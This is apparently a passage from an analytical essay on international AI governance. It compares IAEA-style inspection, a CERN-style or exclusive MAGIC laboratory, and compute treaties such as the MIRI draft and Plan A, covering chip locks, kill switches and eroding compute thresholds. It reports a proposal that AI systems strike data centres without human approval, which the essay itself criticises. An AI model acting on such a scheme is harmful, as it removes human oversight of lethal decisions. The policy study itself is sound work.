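The first obstacle is the IAEA's mandate, which its statute limits to atomic energy. Amending the statute requires approval by two thirds of the members voting at the General Conference, then formal acceptance by two thirds of all members. An amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, approved in 1999, has still not taken effect more than 25 years later. The treaty's parties could avoid this delay by setting up a separate body that borrowed the IAEA's staff and procedures, but that would mean creating a new institution, which they supposedly had no time to do.

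The job would also be new to the IAEA, and nothing in its history shows that it could do it. The IAEA verifies what governments do with nuclear material, while national regulators license reactors and oversee their safety. In the story, it has to enforce standards on private companies, including rules on alignment and cybersecurity, under a licensing system whose capability limit changes from year to year.

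Its staff would need different skills too. The agency employs about 2,500 people, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, but most are not inspectors and few are likely to be experts in training AI models. New inspectors take a six-month course, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025. At two classes of that size a year, the agency would have 22 new inspectors when the treaty's members review their first year of licensing in September 2032. The IAEA has studied AI, but its *Emerging Technologies Workshop* in January 2025 was about using AI to improve nuclear inspections.

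A few dozen inspectors might be enough, because only a few companies in the story obtain licences. The Global AI Security Institute, which governments in the story announced in 2028, is also a better source of experts. A body that combined the institute's researchers with the IAEA's lawyers and experienced inspectors would be more convincing than the IAEA alone.

The timetable is the weakest part. Licensed Utopia allows about a year, whereas the IAEA took 40 years to get from its statute to the Additional Protocol, and members strengthened its powers mainly after a failure had exposed a gap. Governments in the story do have more than three years to prepare, because they start planning an IAEA-style agency in early 2028, well before they sign. Özcan and colleagues write that these plans stay vague and the talks go slowly, which is believable, but the disagreements that slow the talks would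 probably also slow the IAEA's expansion.

The treaty could improve on how the IAEA is funded, because the treaty's charges on licensed companies might free inspectors from depending on dues from the countries they inspect. But it is unclear from the story how much of this revenue, if any, goes to the agency.

### One agency or many?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the nuclear model and proposes a new agency whose powers would grow step by step. It answers the common objection that AI is only software by pointing to the physical resources behind it, which on current trends would reach 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-equivalents for the largest training runs of 2030. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the agency's verification tools one at a time. This is more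 useful than asking whether AI as a whole resembles nuclear technology, because satellite imagery may transfer well to AI even if material accounting does not.

Critics see deeper differences between AI and nuclear technology. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that nuclear safeguards provide real confidence but doubts that they suit AI, partly because AI is digital and hard to detect. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology. Companies use it throughout the economy, so limiting it affects many more people than limiting enriched uranium. Others in Hatz's review note that governments have no shared picture of the danger comparable to Hiroshima. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that the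 comparison itself distorts the debate about regulation.

The software objection is weaker than it looks as long as frontier training needs huge data centres. It is a more serious problem that governments don't share a view of the danger, because they agreed to nuclear inspection after they had seen what the bomb could do. Expanding an agency's powers step by step is sensible in principle, but the IAEA took decades to get the powers it needed that way, and an AI race may not last that long.

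Many researchers expect a regime complex of overlapping institutions rather than a single agency. The Carnegie Endowment reached this view partly because no single body is likely to handle problems as different as scientific assessment, technical standards and military use. *Global AI Governance: Barriers and Pathways Forward* (Roberts et al., 2024) doubts that competing states will create a strong central authority when existing international institutions already work poorly, and recommends strengthening and coordinating those institutions.

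This forecast has held up well. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI and have no power to carry out inspections. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

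China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the treaty establishing it, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders and reports that Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but the Xinhua article mentions no power to inspect data centres or limit training.

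A network of this kind can produce shared research and standards, and the UN panel might eventually give governments a common view of the danger, but the network is a poor substitute for an inspectorate. If the United States stays out of the Chinese body and opposes the UN panel, the two countries with the most advanced AI will share no institution that could check either of them. A scenario could still lead from here to mutual inspection, but probably through a bilateral body like ABACC, with the wider institutions in a supporting role.

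### The premises that matter most

An IAEA for AI depends above all on the two leading countries sharing an interest strong enough for both to admit inspectors. The IAEA itself never needed this, because the superpowers agreed to restrict other countries. The next condition is verifiability, including at undeclared sites. Iraq hid its nuclear work at such sites, and the IAEA is still looking for Iran's undeclared plant. Linkage matters less between the two leaders than for the dozens of other countries in a treaty like Licensed Utopia's. Those countries would want access to AI in return for accepting the treaty's limits, much as NPT members wanted nuclear power.

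Özcan and colleagues argue that the shared interest exists, but their only support for the agency's competence is an analogy to the IAEA, which counts uranium in countries without nuclear weapons.

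## What must be true for a CERN for AI to work?

A joint laboratory would build AI itself, unlike an inspection agency, which checks AI that others build. The usual model for such a laboratory is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but people use "CERN for AI" to mean very different plans. Some want a laboratory that publishes everything it learns, while others want the only laboratory in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI.

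### How CERN works

Governments took almost five years to create CERN. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the main documents, beginning with the physicist Louis de Broglie's message to a 1949 conference in Lausanne. UNESCO passed a resolution in 1950, and a provisional council began planning the laboratory in 1952. The founding treaty opened for signature in July 1953 and took effect in September 1954. The first accelerator started up in 1957.

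CERN's twelve founding members were Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany and Yugoslavia. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, bars the organisation from work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Every three years the members set contributions in proportion to national income, and they can adjust the scale for poorer countries. Each member has one vote, however much it pays.

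CERN's penalties are mild. A member that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote, and two thirds of the members can expel a country that fails to meet its obligations. Members can also leave, usually with one to two years' notice. CERN needs no inspectors to enforce these rules because the main way to cheat is not to pay, and missed payments show up in its accounts.

### Three proposals with the same name

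The proposal closest to CERN itself is an open research laboratory. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI training data, petitioned for a public supercomputer with about 100,000 AI chips, where researchers would build open-source models. A regional public laboratory would pool compute mainly for its members' researchers and companies. The EU body called "CERN for AI" in the Diplomacy scenario by Özcan and colleagues is an example. An exclusive international project would develop the most advanced AI while its members stopped everyone else from doing so.

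| Proposal | What governments must agree on | How a member could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Open research laboratory | Site, budget and research programme | By not paying |
| Regional public laboratory | The same, plus who gets computing time | By not paying or by taking more than its share |
| Exclusive international project | All of this, plus a ban on everyone else | By secretly building advanced AI at home |

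### Sharing the bill

The main problem for open and regional laboratories is cost. Suppose a laboratory costs 100 and five countries split the bill equally. Each values the published results at 8, and the benefits that only members get, such as computing time, training and contracts, at 22. A member pays 20 for benefits worth 30 and gains 10. If one country stays out and the other four go ahead anyway, it still gets the published results, worth 8, for free, so joining is slightly better.

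Now suppose the published results are worth 15 and the members' benefits are also worth 15. Joining still brings a gain of 10, but staying out brings 15. Every country would then prefer to let the others pay, and the laboratory might never open.

This problem may be worse for AI than for physics, since anyone can download a published model and use it. CERN's convention discourages waiting by requiring late joiners to pay for part of the equipment that earlier members bought. An AI laboratory could do the same, or reserve most of its computing time for members.

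In December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a regional version of a CERN for AI, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be a non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

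That sum is large for research but small for frontier AI. The private money is €160 million a year. CERN's budget is more than a billion Swiss francs a year, and the largest American technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres.

The EU's larger plans are still mostly unfunded. When Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced money for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, she compared the project to a CERN for AI. The EU opened a €30 billion call for up to seven of these data centres in July 2026, but only about €1 billion was committed and the chips would still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid to catch up*). Europe would have to build the data centres quickly to keep the pledge the Commission makes to safety researchers in Diplomacy.

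Other European money goes to separate programmes:

- Nineteen EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI, according to Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*.
- RAISE, which gives scientists access to AI tools, relies partly on gifts in kind. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first contributors. It starts with €107 million, according to Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle : l'Europe lance RAISE pour ne pas décrocher en science* (2026).

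A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager has proposed that Europe should have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year…*). In November, founders and scientists asked the European Commission for a dedicated AI budget, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

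Europe can do all of this without an agreement between the United States and China. For the same reason, a European laboratory does little to restrain the race between them. EFAI's purpose is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, so if it succeeds, it may add another competitor. Diplomacy avoids this problem by assigning its European laboratory to safety and security research, which other countries could use without feeling threatened.

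### The case for a single project

The best-known plan for an exclusive project is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of work.) The paper proposes a highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

The case for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is that inspecting finished models is too late, because a system could gain dangerous abilities during training. Someone therefore has to supervise training and be able to stop it. Companies in a race will be reluctant to stop, and safer designs may perform worse, which would lose a careful company customers. MAGIC would avoid this pressure because it would have no competitors. It would start with models of about GPT-4's ability, redesign them until it could prove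 they were safe, and only then make them slowly more capable. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute so that the project can study dangerous systems without racing.

This is a good argument for ending the race, but it doesn't show that there should be only one laboratory. Supervisors could also watch training at several companies, and a cap that applied to all of them would relieve the pressure to hurry. Plan A takes this approach, partly to avoid concentrating power.

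In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that what they call an International Monopoly might need less intrusive inspection, which is a better reason for having one. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody outside the international body has a large computing cluster, whereas if countries kept their own clusters under a cap, inspectors would have to find out what each one was doing.

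The idea of an international monopoly comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American study that became the basis of the Baruch Plan. The report concluded that inspection alone could not provide security, partly because governments would argue endlessly about which nuclear work was acceptable. It therefore recommended international control of nuclear materials. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that an AI monopoly could instead control the supply of advanced chips.

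The monopoly may reduce the need for inspection less than it seems to. A government has few everyday uses for enriched uranium, but companies need huge numbers of AI chips to answer their customers' questions. Unless those chips also move to the monopoly, inspectors must still check that nobody is using them to train a new model.

Hausenloy and colleagues would ban outside training runs of more than about 10^24 operations, a limit that is also very low by today's standards. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would reach the limit in about a month. The ban would therefore have to cover owners too small for Plan A's records, and Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit further as algorithms improved.

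A monopoly might need less policing if it were so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States and the EU might gain such a lead by pooling their resources. But that would be a coalition to win the race, like the one in Plan B, and China would have good reason to fear it.

### What an exclusive project needs

Because the exclusive project depends on a ban, it needs all five premises of a compute treaty. The United States would have to shut down its own companies' most advanced work, which it would do only if it expected to be better off. Both sides would also have to expect to keep dealing with each other, and Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that a single successful breach could end those dealings. The ban would have to be verifiable and lasting, perhaps for many years if MAGIC paused to wait for a breakthrough.

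Linkage is the easiest premise to satisfy. MAGIC would share scientific advances such as new medicines among its members, and giving an existing discovery to one more country costs very little. Sharing could attract countries with no chance of building advanced AI themselves, but it is a weaker offer to the United States, which can already expect such discoveries from its own companies.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue the technical case for having a single project, but they state that they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. They therefore assume that the leading countries have a shared interest.

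Emery-Xu and colleagues examine the politics more closely and find little historical support for the monopoly, whose main model failed in 1946. They compare it with an arrangement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus rules on how the few powers that kept the technology could use it. They regard this as the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. They found no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When states gave up biological weapons, for example, the great powers already had nuclear ones.

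They still think it is too early to rule the monopoly out. It may be easier to achieve with AI than it was with nuclear technology, because the high cost of frontier development could leave only a few developers anyway. That seems plausible, but two or three developers on opposite sides of a military rivalry would be very different from a shared laboratory.

### Who hosts it, who controls it and who can leave?

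The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a better guide to these problems than CERN. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that governments can keep a large project secret. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British team, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union copied it for its first test in 1949.

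Britain's experience also shows how much power a host has, even over a close ally. British scientists worked at Los Alamos under a wartime agreement, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation. The British government then used what its scientists had learned to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

Hausenloy and colleagues would reduce the host's power by choosing a neutral country, and suggest Singapore because it is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both the United States and China. Singapore might struggle to supply the electricity, since its peak demand is about 8 gigawatts and one of the largest training runs of 2030 could use more than half that much. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider spreading MAGIC's work over several sites, but each would need a host and guards.

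Emery‑Xu and colleagues propose putting the facility where any major power could destroy it with a conventional strike, giving each power a "killswitch" if another took control. This might reassure governments that they could stop the project, but it would not help if someone had already copied the models. It would also allow any one of these powers to destroy an expensive shared asset in a panic.

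Controlling the results would also be hard. CERN can publish its work, but MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues reasonably argue that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, more controllable model might make the largest models much more powerful if somebody applied it to them. Members would therefore be funding research they might not be allowed to see.

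Member countries would also have to decide who does the vetting. The United States and China produce more than 40% of the world's output. In a worldwide laboratory under CERN's rules, they would pay about that share of the costs but have only two votes, and neither is likely to let smaller countries outvote it on superintelligence. If votes followed contributions, the two could run the project between them, and poorer countries would have reason to fear being excluded from its benefits. Emery‑Xu and colleagues favour research on technical "keys", which would prevent a training run from starting unless all the major powers consented. This would protect each power from the others, but any one of them could block the work.

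A member country's withdrawal may be the hardest problem. Spain left CERN in 1969 and returned in 1983, and its absence threatened nobody because the results were public. A country that left MAGIC could take home scientists who knew how to build the world's most advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues propose non-disclosure agreements backed by prison sentences, and contracts that bar scientists from similar work elsewhere. These might deter a scientist who wanted to join a private company, but they would be much less useful against a government that wanted its own citizens' help, since its own courts would have to enforce them.

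A shared laboratory also gives both rivals the same knowledge. This eases worries about relative gains while they cooperate, but it removes the lead that would give one side time to respond if the other left. A departing member would mainly need chips to continue alone, which is another reason the project cannot work without strict control of compute.

### Why CERN is weak evidence for an exclusive project

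Eight of CERN's twelve founders belonged to NATO when the convention took effect, and West Germany joined the alliance the next year. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, and Yugoslavia was communist but outside the Soviet bloc. Neither superpower was a member. The Soviet Union and its allies founded their own laboratory at Dubna in 1956, so the two blocs had separate laboratories even for basic physics.

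CERN's members also had little to lose by sharing. The research was expensive, but no government expected it to decide a war. CERN's convention excludes military work and lets members withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their security. Advanced AI would fall under both provisions.

Hausenloy and colleagues note that CERN controls access to its own machines, but it did not require other countries to stop building accelerators, and the United States built several.

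ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer match because China, Russia and the United States are all members, and Russia stayed in after invading Ukraine. It is good evidence that rivals can share an expensive laboratory. But research at ITER is not expected to start until 2034, and its members can still pursue fusion at home, as China and the United States both do.

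## What must be true for a compute treaty to hold?

A compute treaty leaves AI development with companies and governments instead of moving it to a joint laboratory. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, perhaps for decades, while people go on using existing AI.

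### The draft treaty

The main limit is on the number of operations that go into training a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations, to modify a model older than the treaty | Banned |

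The ban begins slightly below the 2025 frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations for its V3 model. In the middle band, developers must hand over their code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list.

Within 120 days, owners would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and house it in a monitored site. Plan A's records cover only companies with at least about 2,800 H100-equivalents, 175 times as many. The 16-chip threshold follows from the limits on training. Sixteen chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24, so a smaller cluster could not practically break the ban.

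Companies could still make AI more capable by improving their algorithms. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered small clusters, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. This may be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

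Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips and update the technical rules. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while outsiders would normally get none. The same rule would largely end American controls on chip exports to China, a sizeable concession to Beijing, though Washington could still block sales of the machines that make chips.

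Taiwan is a harder case, since it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China would not accept it as a signatory. In their MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would copy the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the United States. Friedman criticises Plan A for treating Taiwan as a side issue. Scher and colleagues at least explain how inspectors would get into the factories, but they don't say what would happen to the treaty if China tried to take the island.

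A country under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, ship out or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government determined to race would have little reason to obey that rule, so the rule also depends on the threat of a strike.

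Scher and colleagues sketch six illustrative stages, since they do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. The two governments first declare shared principles, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. In the second stage, they open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test the monitoring, and in the fourth, the treaty takes effect. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and building superintelligence carefully. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the second stage.

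### What its authors assume

Scher and colleagues say the treaty depends on two conditions. The first is that leaders come to see superintelligence as a danger to their own countries, and in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough. The second is that the United States and China together can recruit or restrain everyone else. If the United States paused alone, the pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without the rest of the world, it might last perhaps a couple of years.

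The draft also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing thousands of specialised chips and that the treaty will arrive before AI can do much AI research by itself. If existing models could do such research, stopping new training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people used those models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously have this ability. But by July 2026, according to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. A gradual approach makes the treaty easier to sign, but its six stages may run past 2028, which could make the treaty obsolete.

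The treaty also depends on the two main suspects allowing inspections of undeclared sites on their own territory, a condition Scher and colleagues do not list. Either government could veto such an inspection, because it requires the Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Both governments would still have their intelligence services, and a refusal would itself look suspicious. Even so, the draft treaty is lenient about data centres that countries might hide, though it is strict about those they declare.

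### A shared ceiling and hostage data centres

Plan A's shared ceiling limits what AI can do rather than the amount of computation used to train it. Governments regulate their own companies instead of relying on a global regulator, and each can check whether the others do.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly. They chose to limit operations because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before a company trains it, whereas an inspector can calculate the size of a training run in advance. A capability ceiling avoids banning large but harmless models, but two national regulators may disagree about whether a new method breaks it, as they do over continual learning in 2031 in Plan A.

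Plan A's penalty is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The two countries place new data centres within each other's reach and fit their chips with locks. According to Forethought, American chips work only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need the same from the United States. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches, locks and foreign sites as possible additions to their own draft but leave them out.

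This is an exchange of hostages. The economist Oliver Williamson, whose work on transaction costs influenced Keohane, argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that hostages can support a bargain no court will enforce. A good hostage is valuable to its owner but worthless to its holder, who would otherwise be tempted to keep it. Plan A follows this principle by having each country destroy its own chips before the other can capture them. But a military rival may still gain from destroying a hostage it cannot use if the owner needs it badly enough.

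Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from 2025, relies on threats and requires no agreement or inspections. If one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by hacking if possible and by bombing if necessary.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is off limits | Large training runs and some research | AI above a shared, rising ceiling | Whatever a rival finds too threatening |
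| Who decides | A council on which both powers have a veto | The governments, by bargaining | Each government for itself |
| Who looks for violations | A joint body and both intelligence services | Each country's inspectors | Intelligence services |
| Final penalty | Sabotage of, or strikes on, the violator | Both sides lose their new compute | Sabotage of the violator |

### Who settles a dispute?

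Plan A estimates that it is much more likely to break down than to lose to a covert project, and its terms would leave plenty to argue about. It caps the United States at 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide the permits. Sharing them by population would cut into China's lead, while Washington would object to shares based on what each country already has. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

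Plan A has no procedure for settling such quarrels after bargaining fails and before destruction begins. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this would put governments off signing. An official in Beijing or Washington would want to know what happens before somebody destroys half the economy, and "they bargain and threaten" is a poor answer. The critic doubts that the gap is an oversight, because any tie-breaking rule that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and neither would let smaller countries cast the deciding vote. Without a procedure, there is also little reason to expect the Consortium to keep making wise decisions, as it does in the story.

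One of Plan A's authors replied by inviting the critic to propose something better, and argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if countries had to muddle through case by case. This is a fair defence of Plan A as a goal, but it doesn't answer the objection about signing, because a government that can't see how a crisis would end may refuse a deal that would leave it better off on average.

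The MIRI draft includes the missing procedure, with deadlines, technical reports and a council. But if the United States accuses China, the Council can find a violation only with China's agreement. The procedure would produce evidence and add a few days' delay, after which the United States would face much the same choice as under Plan A.

Superpowers have managed with similarly modest arrangements before. The 1972 ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed suspected violations in private. It had no power to rule against either side, yet it cleared up some ambiguities. It was also slow. The United States detected an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989. Plan A could easily add such a commission, and probably should, but an AI dispute might have to be settled in less than six years.

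### Would vulnerable data centres invite an attack?

Fear of retaliation prevents a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it could protect a cheat, as Forethought points out. Vulnerable data centres can also tempt a country to strike when nobody has cheated. Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose a government values the deal at 10, expects 7 if it strikes first and gets 0 if its rival does. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is about to strike. Striking first is better if

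7 > 10(1 - *p*)

which is true once *p* exceeds 0.3. The rival makes the same calculation, so one side's suspicion gives the other a reason for its own.

The danger is much smaller if a first strike gains little. If its value is 2 instead of 7, *p* must exceed 0.8. Plan A's locks reduce the gain, because if China destroyed America's data centres, Washington could stop sending messages and China's chips would shut down too. That protection fails if a country has secretly disabled its locks, and Forethought worries that a country might do this and then fly in troops to guard its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each owner's forces out of the region.

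A third AI power would complicate enforcement further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within America's reach and some within China's. The United States could then no longer punish Europe by itself, and would have to trust China to do its part.

False alarms are a more basic problem. The critical review observes that radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the evidence of an illegal intelligence explosion might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also remove the last chance for a person to notice a mistake.

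### A threshold that loses its force

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. The table applies this rate to their limits.

| Years after signing | Operations that match a 10^24 run at signing | Cluster that inspectors must track to keep the same control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 H100-equivalents |
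| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

If training methods kept improving at their average rate, inspectors would have to track individual H100 chips after two and a half years. After a little over four years, anyone could match a run at the original limit using fewer than 10^22 operations, and runs that small need no approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

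The ban on research is meant to prevent this. If the ban slowed progress tenfold, the four years would become about 42. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, small clusters would benefit much less than the table implies.

The director-general can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues value the consensus requirement because it makes the limits hard to relax. But when algorithms are improving, a fixed limit becomes looser every year, so a government that wants a weaker treaty can get one by refusing to tighten the limits.

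A capability ceiling does not erode in this way, although it becomes harder to enforce as dangerous training needs less hardware. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress but still publishes the research. Another reader of the announcement would prefer to keep the research secret, with security clearances for researchers and Chinese and American officials inside each other's laboratories. A good objection in the same discussion is that both governments would then know any extremely efficient algorithm that appeared, and either could run it without the other noticing. Publishing the algorithm would be worse, because everyone would have it. Neither treaty survives such a discovery unless both governments are too afraid of the result to use the algorithm.

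### Why a good record of compliance proves little

States keep most of their treaties, and Scher and colleagues find a precedent for nearly every article of their own treaty. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why such a record can mislead in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states usually comply without much threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states mostly sign treaties that require only modest changes in behaviour. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done.

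A small model shows the effect. Suppose a treaty of depth *d* is worth 2*d* a year to each member while everyone complies. A member that cheats gains an extra *d*² for one year, after which cooperation ends and it gets nothing. By the reasoning used for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, complying is at least as good as cheating if the weight on next year satisfies

*w* ≥ *d*/(2 + *d*)

A treaty of depth 1 requires a weight of only 0.33, while a depth of 8 requires 0.8 and a depth of 18 requires 0.9. Governments with a weight of 0.5 can sustain nothing deeper than 2, and if they know this, they will sign nothing deeper. Anyone who later counts violations will find none, but that won't show how the same governments would behave under a treaty of depth 18.

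The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, one of the draft's precedents for a numerical limit, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union could still design and test new warheads under the treaty. The START treaty of 1991 was deeper, since each side had to give up thousands of warheads, but each could still deploy 6,000. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that such provisions are possible, not that they would work for AI.

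A ban on superintelligence would ask governments to forgo enormous wealth and perhaps military supremacy. By that measure it would be among the deepest treaties ever, and would need correspondingly strong enforcement. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by one of the draft's authors, accepts that the perceived rewards are very large but argues that, unlike a nuclear weapon, which gives its owner an advantage, a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too.

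If both governments believed this, the *d*² in the model would vanish and even a total ban would need little enforcement, but the temptation would return in full if either government doubted it. Scher and colleagues keep military action, the harshest measure in their treaty, available partly for cases where the shared interest fails because a government wrongly expects to benefit from a recklessly built superintelligence.

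### Is this still institutionalism?

Threats have a place in institutionalist theory, since tit for tat is a threat to stop cooperating, but none of the trade sanctions Keohane studied resembled an air strike.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on roughly the same threats as a compute treaty but has no institution, so comparing the two is one way to judge what an institution contributes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence depends on countries seeing how close their rivals are to superintelligence, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. A government that sees too little may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Inspectors, declared chips and an agreed compute limit would reduce both errors. Keohane thought the main job of regimes was to supply this kind of information, and here it would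 make deterrence safer.

A realist could still argue that fear of attack keeps the peace and that the inspectors merely improve each side's intelligence. This is largely true of Plan A's penalty and the MIRI draft's Protective Actions. It is less convincing for the rest of the draft, which gives members access to chips that outsiders cannot buy. Members would therefore lose something by leaving even if nobody bombed them, and for most countries that may be reason enough to comply. The United States already has the chips, so its compliance would depend mainly on its own fear of superintelligence and on whether it believed China would carry out the threat.

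## Is it a fault for a scenario to assume its premises?

All scenario authors assume some things without arguing for them, because they would never finish if they had to justify every step. Whether that is a fault depends on what the scenario is for.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener gave one of the earliest formal definitions of a scenario in *The Year 2000* (1967). They described it as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and decision points. The events don't have to be likely. In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Lena Börjeson and colleagues sorted scenarios by purpose. Predictive scenarios are about what will happen, explorative ones are about what can happen, and normative ones are about how to reach a particular goal.

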